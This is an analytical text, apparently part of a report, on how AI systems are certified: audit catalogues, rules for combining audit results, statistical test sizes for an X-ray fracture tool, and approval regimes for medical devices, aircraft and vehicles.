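The catalogue sets no general pass marks, since a value that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Somebody has to choose and defend such minimum values for every system. Leaving out general pass marks makes the catalogue widely applicable, but two assessors could hold similar loan scorers to different standards.

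The assessor finishes by weighing all six dimensions together. The assessor may accept an unmet criterion if the gap stays within reasonable limits and the supplier can plausibly show that a conflict between dimensions makes it unavoidable. For instance, publishing more about how a model works helps users but also helps attackers.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) tested the catalogue on an emotion-recognition system and found that it organised the work well but was cumbersome and slow. Assessors can also use the catalogue to examine several AI components one by one, but it does not address how they interact, and this gap has become more important since 2021. An AI agent that passes work between several models would need additional requirements to cover those interactions.

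### ZHAW and CertX: objectives linked to test methods

The ZHAW and CertX group derived its requirements from 38 documents, including EU legislation, ISO/IEC and IEEE standards, guidance from the European aviation safety agency and Fraunhofer's catalogue. Forster and colleagues give these totals:

| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
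| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

Human oversight has the most objectives but barely more than one means of compliance per objective, while reliability has about three. Forster and colleagues explain that oversight lacks established technical methods and metrics. The number of objectives therefore doesn't show how closely auditors can examine an aspect or how important it is; safety, for example, has only two.

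The scheme's main strength is its link to test methods. The group reviewed 95 technical methods, such as adding noise to images or simulating fog, and selected 50 for trials based on their relevance, their running time, and the computing power and information they need. It keeps the objectives in a project-management program, so a certifier can copy the whole set for each new customer. Separate programs rerun the tests whenever someone changes the model's code or data, so a supplier can notice a failed requirement the same day rather than at the next audit.

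The scheme that Forster and colleagues describe did not yet cover fairness or data privacy, which they planned to add later. They point out that fairness has no universally accepted metrics. A bank could not use a certificate based on that version to judge whether a loan scorer treats groups of applicants equally, so it should ask CertX which version a certificate refers to and whether that version includes fairness. The version matters for the other aspects too, since the first version had 44 objectives and 156 means of compliance for reliability, considerably more than the later one.

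### TÜV AUSTRIA: requirements with stated proof

TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements are the core, and their 13 sections follow a system's life from defining its task, through data collection, model development and inspection, to operation, failure handling and documentation. The auditors use statistical tests on independently drawn data to decide whether the model performs well enough.

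The 2021 edition had about 200 requirements, and Winter and colleagues paired each one with the proof that a supplier must offer. One requires the supplier to have a good reason to use machine learning at all, so the supplier must show that other methods cannot solve the task well enough. Another requires a separate test set. The supplier must show that the test data are representative, that developers did not use them while building the model, and that the model then reached its minimum performance on them. An auditor can check each of these points separately, which makes the entry much more useful than an instruction to "test thoroughly".

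Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes their auditors have seen. Some suppliers built a learning system for a task that simple rules could solve. Others imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them, so the model was never trained or tested on the real conditions. Others did not log when a backup mechanism took over, so they could not trace the errors that had triggered it.

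The other two pillars are narrower. The software pillar sets only a baseline, and systems with relevant security risks need a separate certificate under a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. The privacy pillar focuses on the core duties of data protection law. The full catalogue is not public, as Autischer and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot apply it or compare it entry by entry with Fraunhofer's. In September 2025, the certificate was unaccredited and did not count as an assessment under the AI Act.

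### Combining the results

At the end of an audit, the assessor must turn dozens or hundreds of findings into one decision. The strictest rule is that the system must meet every requirement. Winter and colleagues come close to this rule. They assign each system to one of four levels based on the harm it could do, and the system must fulfil every requirement for its own level and the levels below. It must fulfil requirements marked critical entirely.

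This rule counts every failure, but it is sensitive to auditors' mistakes. Suppose an auditor has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a system on each requirement it meets, and the mistakes are independent. A system that meets all 200 of its requirements would then pass with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In practice, auditors need a way to separate serious failures from trivial ones, and Winter and colleagues divide negative findings into substantial and non-substantial.

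A weighted score is less strict. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate one. The assessor converts each result to a scale from 0 (the quality is absent) to 1 (the system fully satisfies the criterion), then combines the results, for example by taking their average, their minimum or a sum that gives important qualities more weight.

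Suppose the loan scorer gets these results, with the officers' 30% catch rate as its score for oversight, and needs 0.80 overall:

| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.95 |
| Data protection | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 0.90 |
| Security | 0.90 |
| Fairness | 0.85 |
| Human oversight | 0.30 |

The average is 4.85 / 6 ≈ 0.81, so the scorer passes, although its officers miss most of its errors. Under the minimum rule it gets 0.30 and fails. The other five scores average 0.91, so with a weighted sum the scorer passes if oversight has less than about 18% of the total weight. Whoever sets the weights in effect decides the outcome, and a supplier that may choose them after seeing the results can nearly always find weights that let the system pass.

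A weighted sum also treats the qualities as independent, which Mattioli and colleagues consider a major limitation. Good explanations, for example, do little good if no one reviews the decisions, yet they still add their full score to the sum. More elaborate formulas can account for such interactions, but someone has to assign a number to each one, and the result can easily look more exact than it is. Mattioli and colleagues point out that trustworthiness cannot, strictly speaking, be measured, because unlike length, it has no reference quantity to compare it with.

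Averages can also hide failures within a single requirement. Mobile cranes make up only 3% of the labelled vehicles in the construction-site images. Based on the recall figures that Billeter and colleagues report, the model finds about 82% of all vehicles. If it missed every crane, that figure would fall only to about 80%. Averaging recall over the seven vehicle types, which gives cranes the same weight as excavators, would make the loss more visible, because the average would fall from 83% to 74%. A separate minimum for each type would be safer still. With a minimum of 80% recall, the model would fail on both dump trucks and cranes, and the supplier would know which types to fix.

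Another option is to grade each dimension separately without combining the grades. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a proposal by the AI Ethics Impact Group, which modelled its quality levels on the energy labels for household appliances. A bank could then see that a system has an A for data protection but an E for oversight, and decide whether that is acceptable. This suits buyers who understand the grades, but rejected loan applicants don't get to choose the system that scores them. Requiring a minimum in every dimension that matters protects them better, and the grades can then show how far a system exceeds that minimum.

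## Fitting the assessment to one system: intended use, pass marks and sample size

The catalogues cover many kinds of AI system, so they don't set a limit on how many broken bones an X-ray tool may miss. Someone has to set that limit for each tool, after defining what is being assessed, who will use it and on which patients. These choices can greatly benefit an applicant with a mediocre tool.

Auditors find the choices difficult too. Sewandono (2023), in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm. The auditors compiled each client's list of questions from several published frameworks and had trouble deciding which questions were relevant.

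### From the boundary to the test plan

Take a tool that examines X-rays in emergency departments and marks suspected fractures for the doctor. A sensible order of work, with a reasonable division of the decisions, would be this:

| Step | For the fracture tool | Who should decide | How an applicant could make it easier to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the boundary of the assessment object | The whole tool, including the software that prepares the image and displays the warning | The certification body, on the applicant's proposal | Submit only the model and feed it clean images |
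| State the intended use | Marking suspected fractures for a doctor, who makes the diagnosis | The provider | Call the tool an "aid", so that every miss looks like the doctor's fault |
| Describe the operating conditions | Patients, body parts, X-ray machines, hospitals | The provider, with a check by independent radiologists | Exclude children, ribs or blurred images |
| Rate the harm of each failure | A missed hip fracture is worse than a false alarm | The assessor, after asking doctors and patients | Assume that doctors will catch most misses |
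| Select the requirements that apply | Accuracy and oversight, among others | The assessor, from the scheme's catalogue | Argue that the hardest ones are irrelevant |
| Fix the pass marks | At most 1% of fractures missed | Disputed | Wait for the results before choosing |
| Plan the tests | Number of patients, their source, the rule for passing | The assessor | Supply the test images |

Under EU law, the provider decides a system's intended use, which the AI Act calls its "intended purpose". Recital 74 calls for a level of accuracy appropriate to that purpose. Suppose the tool misses 0.5% of fractures in arms and legs but 6% of those in ribs, and ribs make up a tenth of all fractures. It misses 1.05% overall and fails. If the provider narrows the intended use to arms and legs, the tool misses only 0.5% and could pass.

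There is nothing wrong with this if hospitals know about it. A narrow certificate for a tool that works is more useful than no certificate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) formally allows such narrowing. Where its statistical method fails, the assessor may certify part of the domain and must flag the rest as uncertified. But a salesperson might still demonstrate the tool on ribs, so an assessor should compare the stated use with the instructions and the advertising. The certification body should also print on the certificate what share of ordinary patients it covers. Images that the tool declines to read should count as not covered, because otherwise a tool could pass by refusing every difficult image.

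The operating conditions take more work to define. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) lists factors including the physical and digital surroundings, the region, the data sources, how users interact with the system, its tasks, and technical limits such as response time. For the fracture tool, the conditions might cover patients of any age with a suspected arm or leg fracture, in Austrian emergency departments, with two X-ray views from a digital machine of a stated resolution. A hospital can compare its own patients and machines with these conditions before it buys the tool. Schweighofer and colleagues report that one typical mistake in the systems they audited was to train and test a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when it was intended for use throughout Europe.

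To choose among requirements, Sewandono borrowed a method from sustainability reporting, in which the people affected rank topics by importance. In a mock audit of Public Eye, Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, visitors' rankings led to a shorter list of questions on privacy, transparency and fairness. The method is a good way to learn what people worry about, but visitors can't be expected to know that a camera system might miscount in the rain, so their answers are a better reason to add a requirement than to drop one.

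Who should set the pass mark is less settled. Schweighofer and colleagues base the decision partly on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) leaves the tolerable error rate to the workflow's owner, which for the fracture tool would be the hospital. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the pass mark openly and in advance, much as governments set speed limits knowing that some people will still die in accidents.

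Levy and Perl have the better argument when the harm falls on outsiders, because the developer saves money with a lenient pass mark and a patient whose fracture is missed has no say in it. They also point out that no major regulatory framework gives such numbers yet. Until an authority does, a certification body can at least publish the pass mark and its reasons for choosing it before testing begins.

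### Random cases, risk-based pass marks and fresh tests

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) makes the best-known case for making statistical tests central to certification. They argued that the draft AI Act demanded a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells certificates based on this approach, so they were also arguing for their own product.

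Nessler and colleagues start from the premise that learned systems are unpredictable. A model that handles three similar X-rays correctly may fail on a fourth, so the only way to find out how often it fails is to test it on randomly chosen cases and count the failures. They require three things for this count to be meaningful.

The first is a description, in words, of how to draw random cases, since nobody can write down a formula for every X-ray that might reach an emergency department. For example, the assessor lists every patient who met the operating conditions last year at any of the participating hospitals and draws cases from the list at random. Another assessor could repeat this and should get a similar result.

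*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates what happens without such a process. A program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers both work carefully, but one uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the program's accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this by weighting their cat and dog results by that ratio.

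Wiesbrock's solution is to write down how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on each other (snow is more likely in winter), then have software draw test cases in those proportions. This comes closer to a formula than Nessler and colleagues thought possible. It works for features that someone can name and count, such as weather on a railway line, but two foggy photographs can still differ in ways the written description does not include.

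Verbal descriptions have a related problem, since two radiologists may disagree about who has a "suspected fracture". Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a legal idea and read the text as an average informed user would. A practical check would be to show several radiologists the same 100 borderline cases and ask which ones the description includes. If they often disagree, the provider should rewrite the description.

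The second requirement is a pass mark derived from risk. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 10,000 fractures a year, and doctors notice 80% of those that the tool misses. If the authority tolerates 20 patients a year going home with an undetected fracture, the tool may miss at most 20 / (10,000 × 0.2) = 1% of fractures. The 80% is the weak point in this calculation because it could fall if doctors come to trust the tool. If they noticed only half of its misses, a 1% miss rate would send 50 patients a year home with an undetected fracture, and the pass mark would have to be 0.4%.

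The third requirement is a test on fresh, independent cases. No information about these cases may reach the training process, even through what the engineers know. Nessler and colleagues therefore call it a fallacy to certify systems with a fixed test set, however carefully assembled. Fixed sets are fine for comparing training methods in research, but once a certificate depends on one, suppliers have a strong reason to tune their systems to it, and nobody can rule out that they did.

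An independent body could keep the test set secret, but this would help only for a while. A supplier who fails, learns the score, changes the tool and tries again gradually fits the tool to the secret set. Using fresh cases avoids this problem but requires new data for every test.

Nessler and colleagues are equally critical of treating "representative" training data as proof of fairness or accuracy. Because training does not give every example equal influence, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still do worse on women. Developers may also deliberately over-represent rare fractures in the training set to get a better tool. Only a test of the finished model can show how it treats each group. They conclude that rules restricting the design of training sets are "at best futile and at worst counterproductive".

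They are right about proof, but the conclusion goes too far. For a small group, the test may include only ten patients, which is too few to show whether the system works for that group. If the auditor then learns that the training set contained no one from the group, the auditor has good reason to worry and to look for more test cases. Article 10 of the AI Act as adopted also covers the representativeness of training data, so a provider of a high-risk system has to address it anyway.

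### How many fractures the test needs

A good score on a small test may be luck. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a system needs 90% accuracy and gets 94 of 100 cases right. A system that was only 90% accurate would do at least this well about 12% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit on false passes. With 188 right out of 200, the score is the same but the probability falls to about 3%, and the system passes.

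The same reasoning gives the size of the fracture test. The tool must miss at most 1% of fractures, at 95% confidence, which means that a tool that misses more than this should pass no more than 5% of the time. Suppose the assessor allows no misses at all in the test. A tool that misses exactly 1% finds one fracture with probability 0.99 and *n* fractures in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The assessor needs

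0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 fractures. If the assessor allows one miss, the tool can pass in two ways, with no miss or with exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The smallest number that satisfies this is 473. The larger test is no more lenient towards bad tools, and it is kinder to good ones, as the chances of passing show:

| Tool's true miss rate | 299 fractures, no miss allowed | 473 fractures, one miss allowed |
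|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

*Available Guardrails* (2026) calls this chance the "certificate availability" and gives a formula for calculating it before the test. A supplier should calculate it, because a tool that misses half as many fractures as the pass mark allows will probably still fail both tests. It needs a much larger sample to show that it is good enough.

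The assessor needs about 1,495 patients to find 299 fractures if one patient in five has one. The other 1,196 or so can be used to measure false alarms. These need a second pass mark, because a tool that reports a fracture in every X-ray misses none and would otherwise pass. If that pass mark is a 10% false alarm rate, at the same confidence, the tool can raise up to about 100 false alarms among these patients and still pass.

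Somebody must also establish which patients really have a fracture, and mistakes here can make even a perfect tool fail. Suppose 1% of the "fractures" are healthy bones that a radiologist misread. A perfect tool will correctly report no fracture in those cases, but the assessor will count each as a miss. If no misses are allowed, the tool will pass only 5% of the time. A strict pass mark is therefore of little use unless the diagnoses come from a CT scan, a later check-up or another source more reliable than a quick look at the same X-ray.

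If children, adults under 65 and older people must each pass separately, the test needs 3 × 299 = 897 fractures, or about 4,485 patients if one in five patients in each group has a fracture. The assessor would have to recruit by age, since a random sample of 897 fractures would rarely split evenly between the groups. A tool that misses only 0.1% of fractures in each group has a 41% chance of passing all three tests, compared with 74% for one.

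A system that takes several tests usually has to meet a stricter standard in each, because every test is another chance of a false pass. Whether this tool has to depends on what the certificate covers. If it must pass in all three groups to get any certificate, the standard can stay the same, because a tool that is bad for children has at most a 5% chance of passing the children's test. But if the supplier can get a certificate for whichever groups pass, a tool that is just bad enough to deserve none has about a 14% chance of getting at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by three. Each group then needs 408 fractures, or 1,224 in all.

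All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Three X-rays of one broken wrist are nearly the same case, so the assessor should count patients instead of images. Patients from one hospital aren't fully independent either, because they share its machines and staff. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction for such clusters. With *m* cases per cluster and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective sample size is roughly the number of cases divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If the 299 fractures come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 157 independent ones.

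The assessor also has to choose the rule before the test starts. An assessor might otherwise test 299 fractures and, if the tool misses one, continue to 473 and apply the other rule. A tool that misses 1% of fractures would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Testers who want to look at the results as they come in can use bounds designed for this, like those in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), but they need somewhat more data.

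Repeated attempts are a bigger problem, because a supplier that submits the same unsuitable tool ten times, with new patients each time, has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A certification scheme should therefore record failed attempts and require a real change to the tool before another attempt. Without that record, a supplier could also make each attempt at a different certification body.

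### Failures too rare to count

If a system passes all *n* test cases, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Kaur calculates, for harmful answers from chatbots, that showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 cases without a failure, and showing one below one in 10,000 takes 29,956. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives a figure of about three billion runs without a failure for the aviation standard, a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion. The best-known example of this problem is the number of miles a self-driving car would need to drive.

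Levy and Perl use aviation's figure as the pass mark for an automatic braking system. They suggest planning the sample with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Under this inequality, estimating a failure rate to within one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. Their braking example is a proof of concept, not a test of a real car, and the test seems impractical in this form.

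Nessler and colleagues accept that large samples are often unavoidable, but allow some shortcuts if a precise mathematical argument supports them. One is to test dangerous conditions more often than they occur. If one fracture in 100 is of a kind that is especially harmful to miss, a random sample would need about 29,900 fractures to include 299 of that kind. An assessor who looks for them specifically needs only the 299, and can give them less weight when calculating the overall result. This method works only for dangers that someone has already identified.

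Synthetic cases are another shortcut. A simulator can produce a million X-rays overnight, but success on them is strong evidence that the system works only if the simulated fractures are as hard to see as real ones. The supplier has to show this with real images. Nessler and colleagues regard the gap between simulated and real data as an unsolved problem for certification.

Mathematical proof can also reduce the number of tests. If engineers prove that a program is correct on all but a thousandth of the inputs it will receive, they only need to test that thousandth, which cuts three billion runs to three million. Such proofs are realistic for ordinary software and very small neural networks. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a modern image model.

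The remaining option is a safety case, a structured argument from several kinds of evidence that the whole arrangement is safe enough. For example, a radiologist might review every X-ray the next morning. If the tool misses 1% of fractures and the radiologist independently misses 2%, both miss one in 5,000, and no test has to show that the tool achieves that rate alone. But people and software tend to struggle with the same faint fractures. If the radiologist misses 30% of the fractures that the tool missed, the combined rate is one in 333. An assessor who accepts the argument should ask for data on this overlap, which are scarce because a good tool produces few misses to study.

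### Changing patients, attackers and open-ended systems

A test result applies to the population the test cases came from. Suppose the tool misses 0.5% of fractures in patients under 80 and 4% in older patients. If a tenth of all fractures are in older patients, it misses 0.85% overall and meets the 1% pass mark. In a hospital where older patients have 40% of the fractures, it misses 1.9% and fails.

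If the certification body publishes the results for each age group, the second hospital can do this calculation before it buys the tool. Weighting can account for a different mix of the kinds of patients in the test, but not for a new X-ray machine whose images are unlike any in the test. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want systems to recognise such unfamiliar inputs and either warn the user or decline to answer. The certificate also needs rules for retesting after changes.

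Attackers are harder to account for because they do not choose inputs at random. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random tests cannot predict how well a system will withstand someone who searches for its weak points. An assessor can hire people to attack the system, but their attempts must be counted differently. Kaur counts 100 chatbot prompts as one trial if an expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer.

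One such trial can still be informative. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of sound ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a sound system as with a vulnerable one. Two independent failures are 81 times as likely. The assessor has to measure these rates by trying the same campaign on systems already known to be vulnerable or sound. Without that comparison, the campaign may have failed only because the experts running it lacked skill.

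This approach is hardest to apply to open-ended systems. Users of a chat assistant can type anything and rephrase their request if they dislike the answer. Nessler and colleagues suggest certifying only the responses to typical first prompts, which an assessor can sample at random. This is feasible, but it leaves out the rest of the conversation, and users with a harmful aim will rarely stop at the first prompt.

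Even typical prompts are hard to collect. Kaur compared two widely used sets of safety-test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some difference is expected because test designers want hostile prompts, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. But an assessor can't use a perfect score on such prompts to put a limit on how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use, unless they can explain why the two should be related.

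For an AI agent, the inputs also depend on what the agent has just done, since a wrong click leads to a different screen. A bank could still define a narrow job, such as copying invoices into its accounts, draw several hundred past invoices at random, and count how many the agent handles correctly from start to finish. A certificate based on this test would cover invoices at that bank. It would provide very little evidence of how well the same agent would perform with access to email and instructions to deal with whatever comes in.

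## Medical devices, aircraft and road vehicles: adapting established safety approval

A company can sell an invoice agent without outside approval, but it normally needs an authority or a notified body to approve software that reads X-rays, helps to fly an aircraft or drives a taxi before selling it. Regulators in these fields had approval procedures long before products contained trained models, and they have kept those procedures and added to them. The additions differ because regulators in each field have different standards of evidence. Medical regulators want results from patients, while aviation authorities mainly examine how engineers built and checked the equipment. Road authorities ask for some of each, and in the United States they leave much of the judgement to the manufacturer.

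### Medical devices

A medical approval covers a device only for its stated purpose. If the fracture tool is approved for adults' arms and legs, its maker cannot advertise it for children or for bone tumours without new evidence.

EU device law sorts software into classes by the harm a wrong result could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could kill the patient. Manufacturers of software in class IIa or higher need a certificate from a notified body, which reviews their quality management and clinical evidence. The evidence must show that the software's output is medically connected to the illness, that the software computes that output correctly, and that the results are right for the intended patients.

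In the United States a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews devices itself. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A comparison on stored images is often enough. This route is quick, but the older device may have been approved by comparison with a still older one, so a new device can be several products removed from the last one tested in a trial with patients. New kinds of moderate-risk device take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

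IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised by the De Novo route in April 2018, had much better evidence than a comparison of stored images. It checks photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes, without needing a doctor to interpret them. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after a few hours' training. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. The study team had set targets beforehand, requiring the device to find at least 85% of the patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

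The trial used new patients, the intended users and an independent reference for the correct diagnosis, as a certifier should want. But only 198 of the 819 patients with usable results had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The measured rate exceeded the target, but the trial is too small to show that the true rate does.

The share of referrals that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. About a quarter of the patients in the trial had the disease, and at that rate three out of four people whom the device refers to a specialist need to go. If only 10% have it, then with the same accuracy about half of the people it refers do not have the disease.

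For machine learning, the FDA has mainly added a way for manufacturers to agree with it on model updates in advance. The EU has added a second law.

### The AI Act on top of device law

Software that needs a notified body under medical device law is usually also high-risk under the AI Act, so its manufacturer must meet two sets of requirements. In the first half of 2026, legislators argued about whether to keep both.

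The dispute was over whether medical device law should be listed in Section A or Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products in Section A. Almost nothing in the Act applies directly to products in Section B, so the European Commission adds the AI requirements to the sector's own rules instead. The European Parliament's position of March 2026 would have moved medical devices to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) records. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had asked for a single route through device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that go with it.

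According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the negotiators' agreement of 7 May settled the question for manufacturers by leaving devices in Section A. Machinery moved to Section B. MedTech Europe attributes the difference to sustained pressure from Germany on behalf of industrial AI.

The industry's complaint about duplicate paperwork is reasonable, since both laws require risk management, technical files and a quality management system. But moving the requirements is harmless only if somebody rewrites them in full and on time, and the campaigners had no guarantee that this would happen.

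The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), combines the two assessments but keeps the two laws separate. One notified body therefore checks the fracture tool against both sets of requirements.

The Commission's planned cuts to duplicate requirements may bring some relief. They can affect duties such as those on risk management, data, documentation and oversight, but only if the overall level of protection stays the same. The bigger change, moving devices to Section B, also remains possible. The Commission proposed it in December 2025 in a separate package on device law, described in LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), and the May agreement on the AI Act did not decide that proposal.

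### Aircraft: checking how engineers built it

Aviation authorities themselves decide whether to approve types of aircraft, individual pieces of equipment and the ground systems that air traffic controllers use. The authority is usually the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The answer sets the assurance level, which determines how much checking the developers have to do. These are the levels for large aeroplanes, with the failure rate the rules tolerate and the failure-free hours that would demonstrate it at 95% confidence by testing alone:

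| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people on board | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

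Nobody can fly three billion test hours, so aviation approval relies on records of how the software was developed. For conventional software at level A, developers trace the code back to written requirements, and independent colleagues check much of the work.

Training a model breaks this chain, because the model's details do not trace back to the function's purpose. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the industry's standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies this as a gap in the current approach.

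In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Developers describe the operating conditions in detail, show that their data cover these conditions, train the model and test how well it performs on cases it has not seen. The model then has to be converted to run on the aircraft's computer, often in a compressed form. Compression can change its answers, so developers test the converted model again on that hardware. Where they cannot fully explain or verify the model, they have to deal with the remaining risk in another way. For example, a conventional instrument could check the output of a landing aid that finds the runway by camera.

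EASA also distinguishes three levels of AI by the role people play. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. For example, it might manage the speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved.

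### What aviation keeps out

At first, EASA plans to refuse even a system that passes these checks if its learned component contains parts at level A or B. This limit applies to supervised learning, in which the training data contain the right answers. For unsupervised learning, in which they don't, the highest level EASA plans to accept is D. Designers of ordinary systems can sometimes lower the level of a part because another part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this inside a learned component.

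Based on the table of hours, level C seems a reasonable limit. A fleet can accumulate 300,000 hours in service, so operators would eventually find out whether the learning assurance had worked. At level B, they would need a hundred times as many hours.

An aircraft's AI model may not learn during flight and must stay as it was at approval. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as requiring developers to train new versions offline and introduce them through controlled, documented changes. A system that adapted to each pilot during a flight would have no fixed version to approve.

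None of this is binding law yet, though EASA can already apply the concept paper to individual projects. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each part of aviation. The AI Act has only an indirect role, because aviation is in Section B. Aviation rulemakers must take the Act's requirements into account. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the 2026 amendment as a technical correction that extended this duty to seven more articles of aviation law.

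In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft of the next concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. But the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this goes too far, since ordinary autopilots already act on their own under a pilot's supervision. The association has a stronger case for rejecting systems whose processing nobody can trace after an accident.

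The industry's own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The joint committee has existed since 2019. A ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the target at that point was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The August 2025 draft covers supervised models that stop learning before they go into service. It leaves out information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports, and a report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. The draft's upper limit for aircraft is level C, the same as EASA's, but for some ground systems it goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper. Unless EASA raises its limit, it could therefore refuse a tool for air traffic controllers that fully complies with the finished standard.

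Developers of office tools can face lighter requirements. EASA (2026) told other countries' authorities that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The tool needs qualification if people rely on its output for safety work without such a check. An assistant that drafts certification documents could fall into either category, depending on how carefully engineers check the drafts.

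The clearest decision so far is the refusal of levels A and B. Dubois (2024) reports in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's AI programme manager expected a first Level 1 system could be certified in 2025. The nearest thing to a learned system with an established approval route is probably ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Engineers modelled how aircraft encounters develop and how bad each outcome is, and a computer worked out the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table. Manufacturers can get the equipment approved under an FAA technical standard. But a table is much easier to assess than a neural network, because an assessor can look up any entry.

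### Road vehicles and the safety case

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a national authority approves each type of vehicle under UN regulations before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves while the person at the wheel does something else. Assessors examine the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on tracks and public roads. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. The system could take over only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and the driver had to be ready to take back control. The UN's working party on automated vehicles has since drafted a much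 broader regulation, which it sent to its parent body in 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service.

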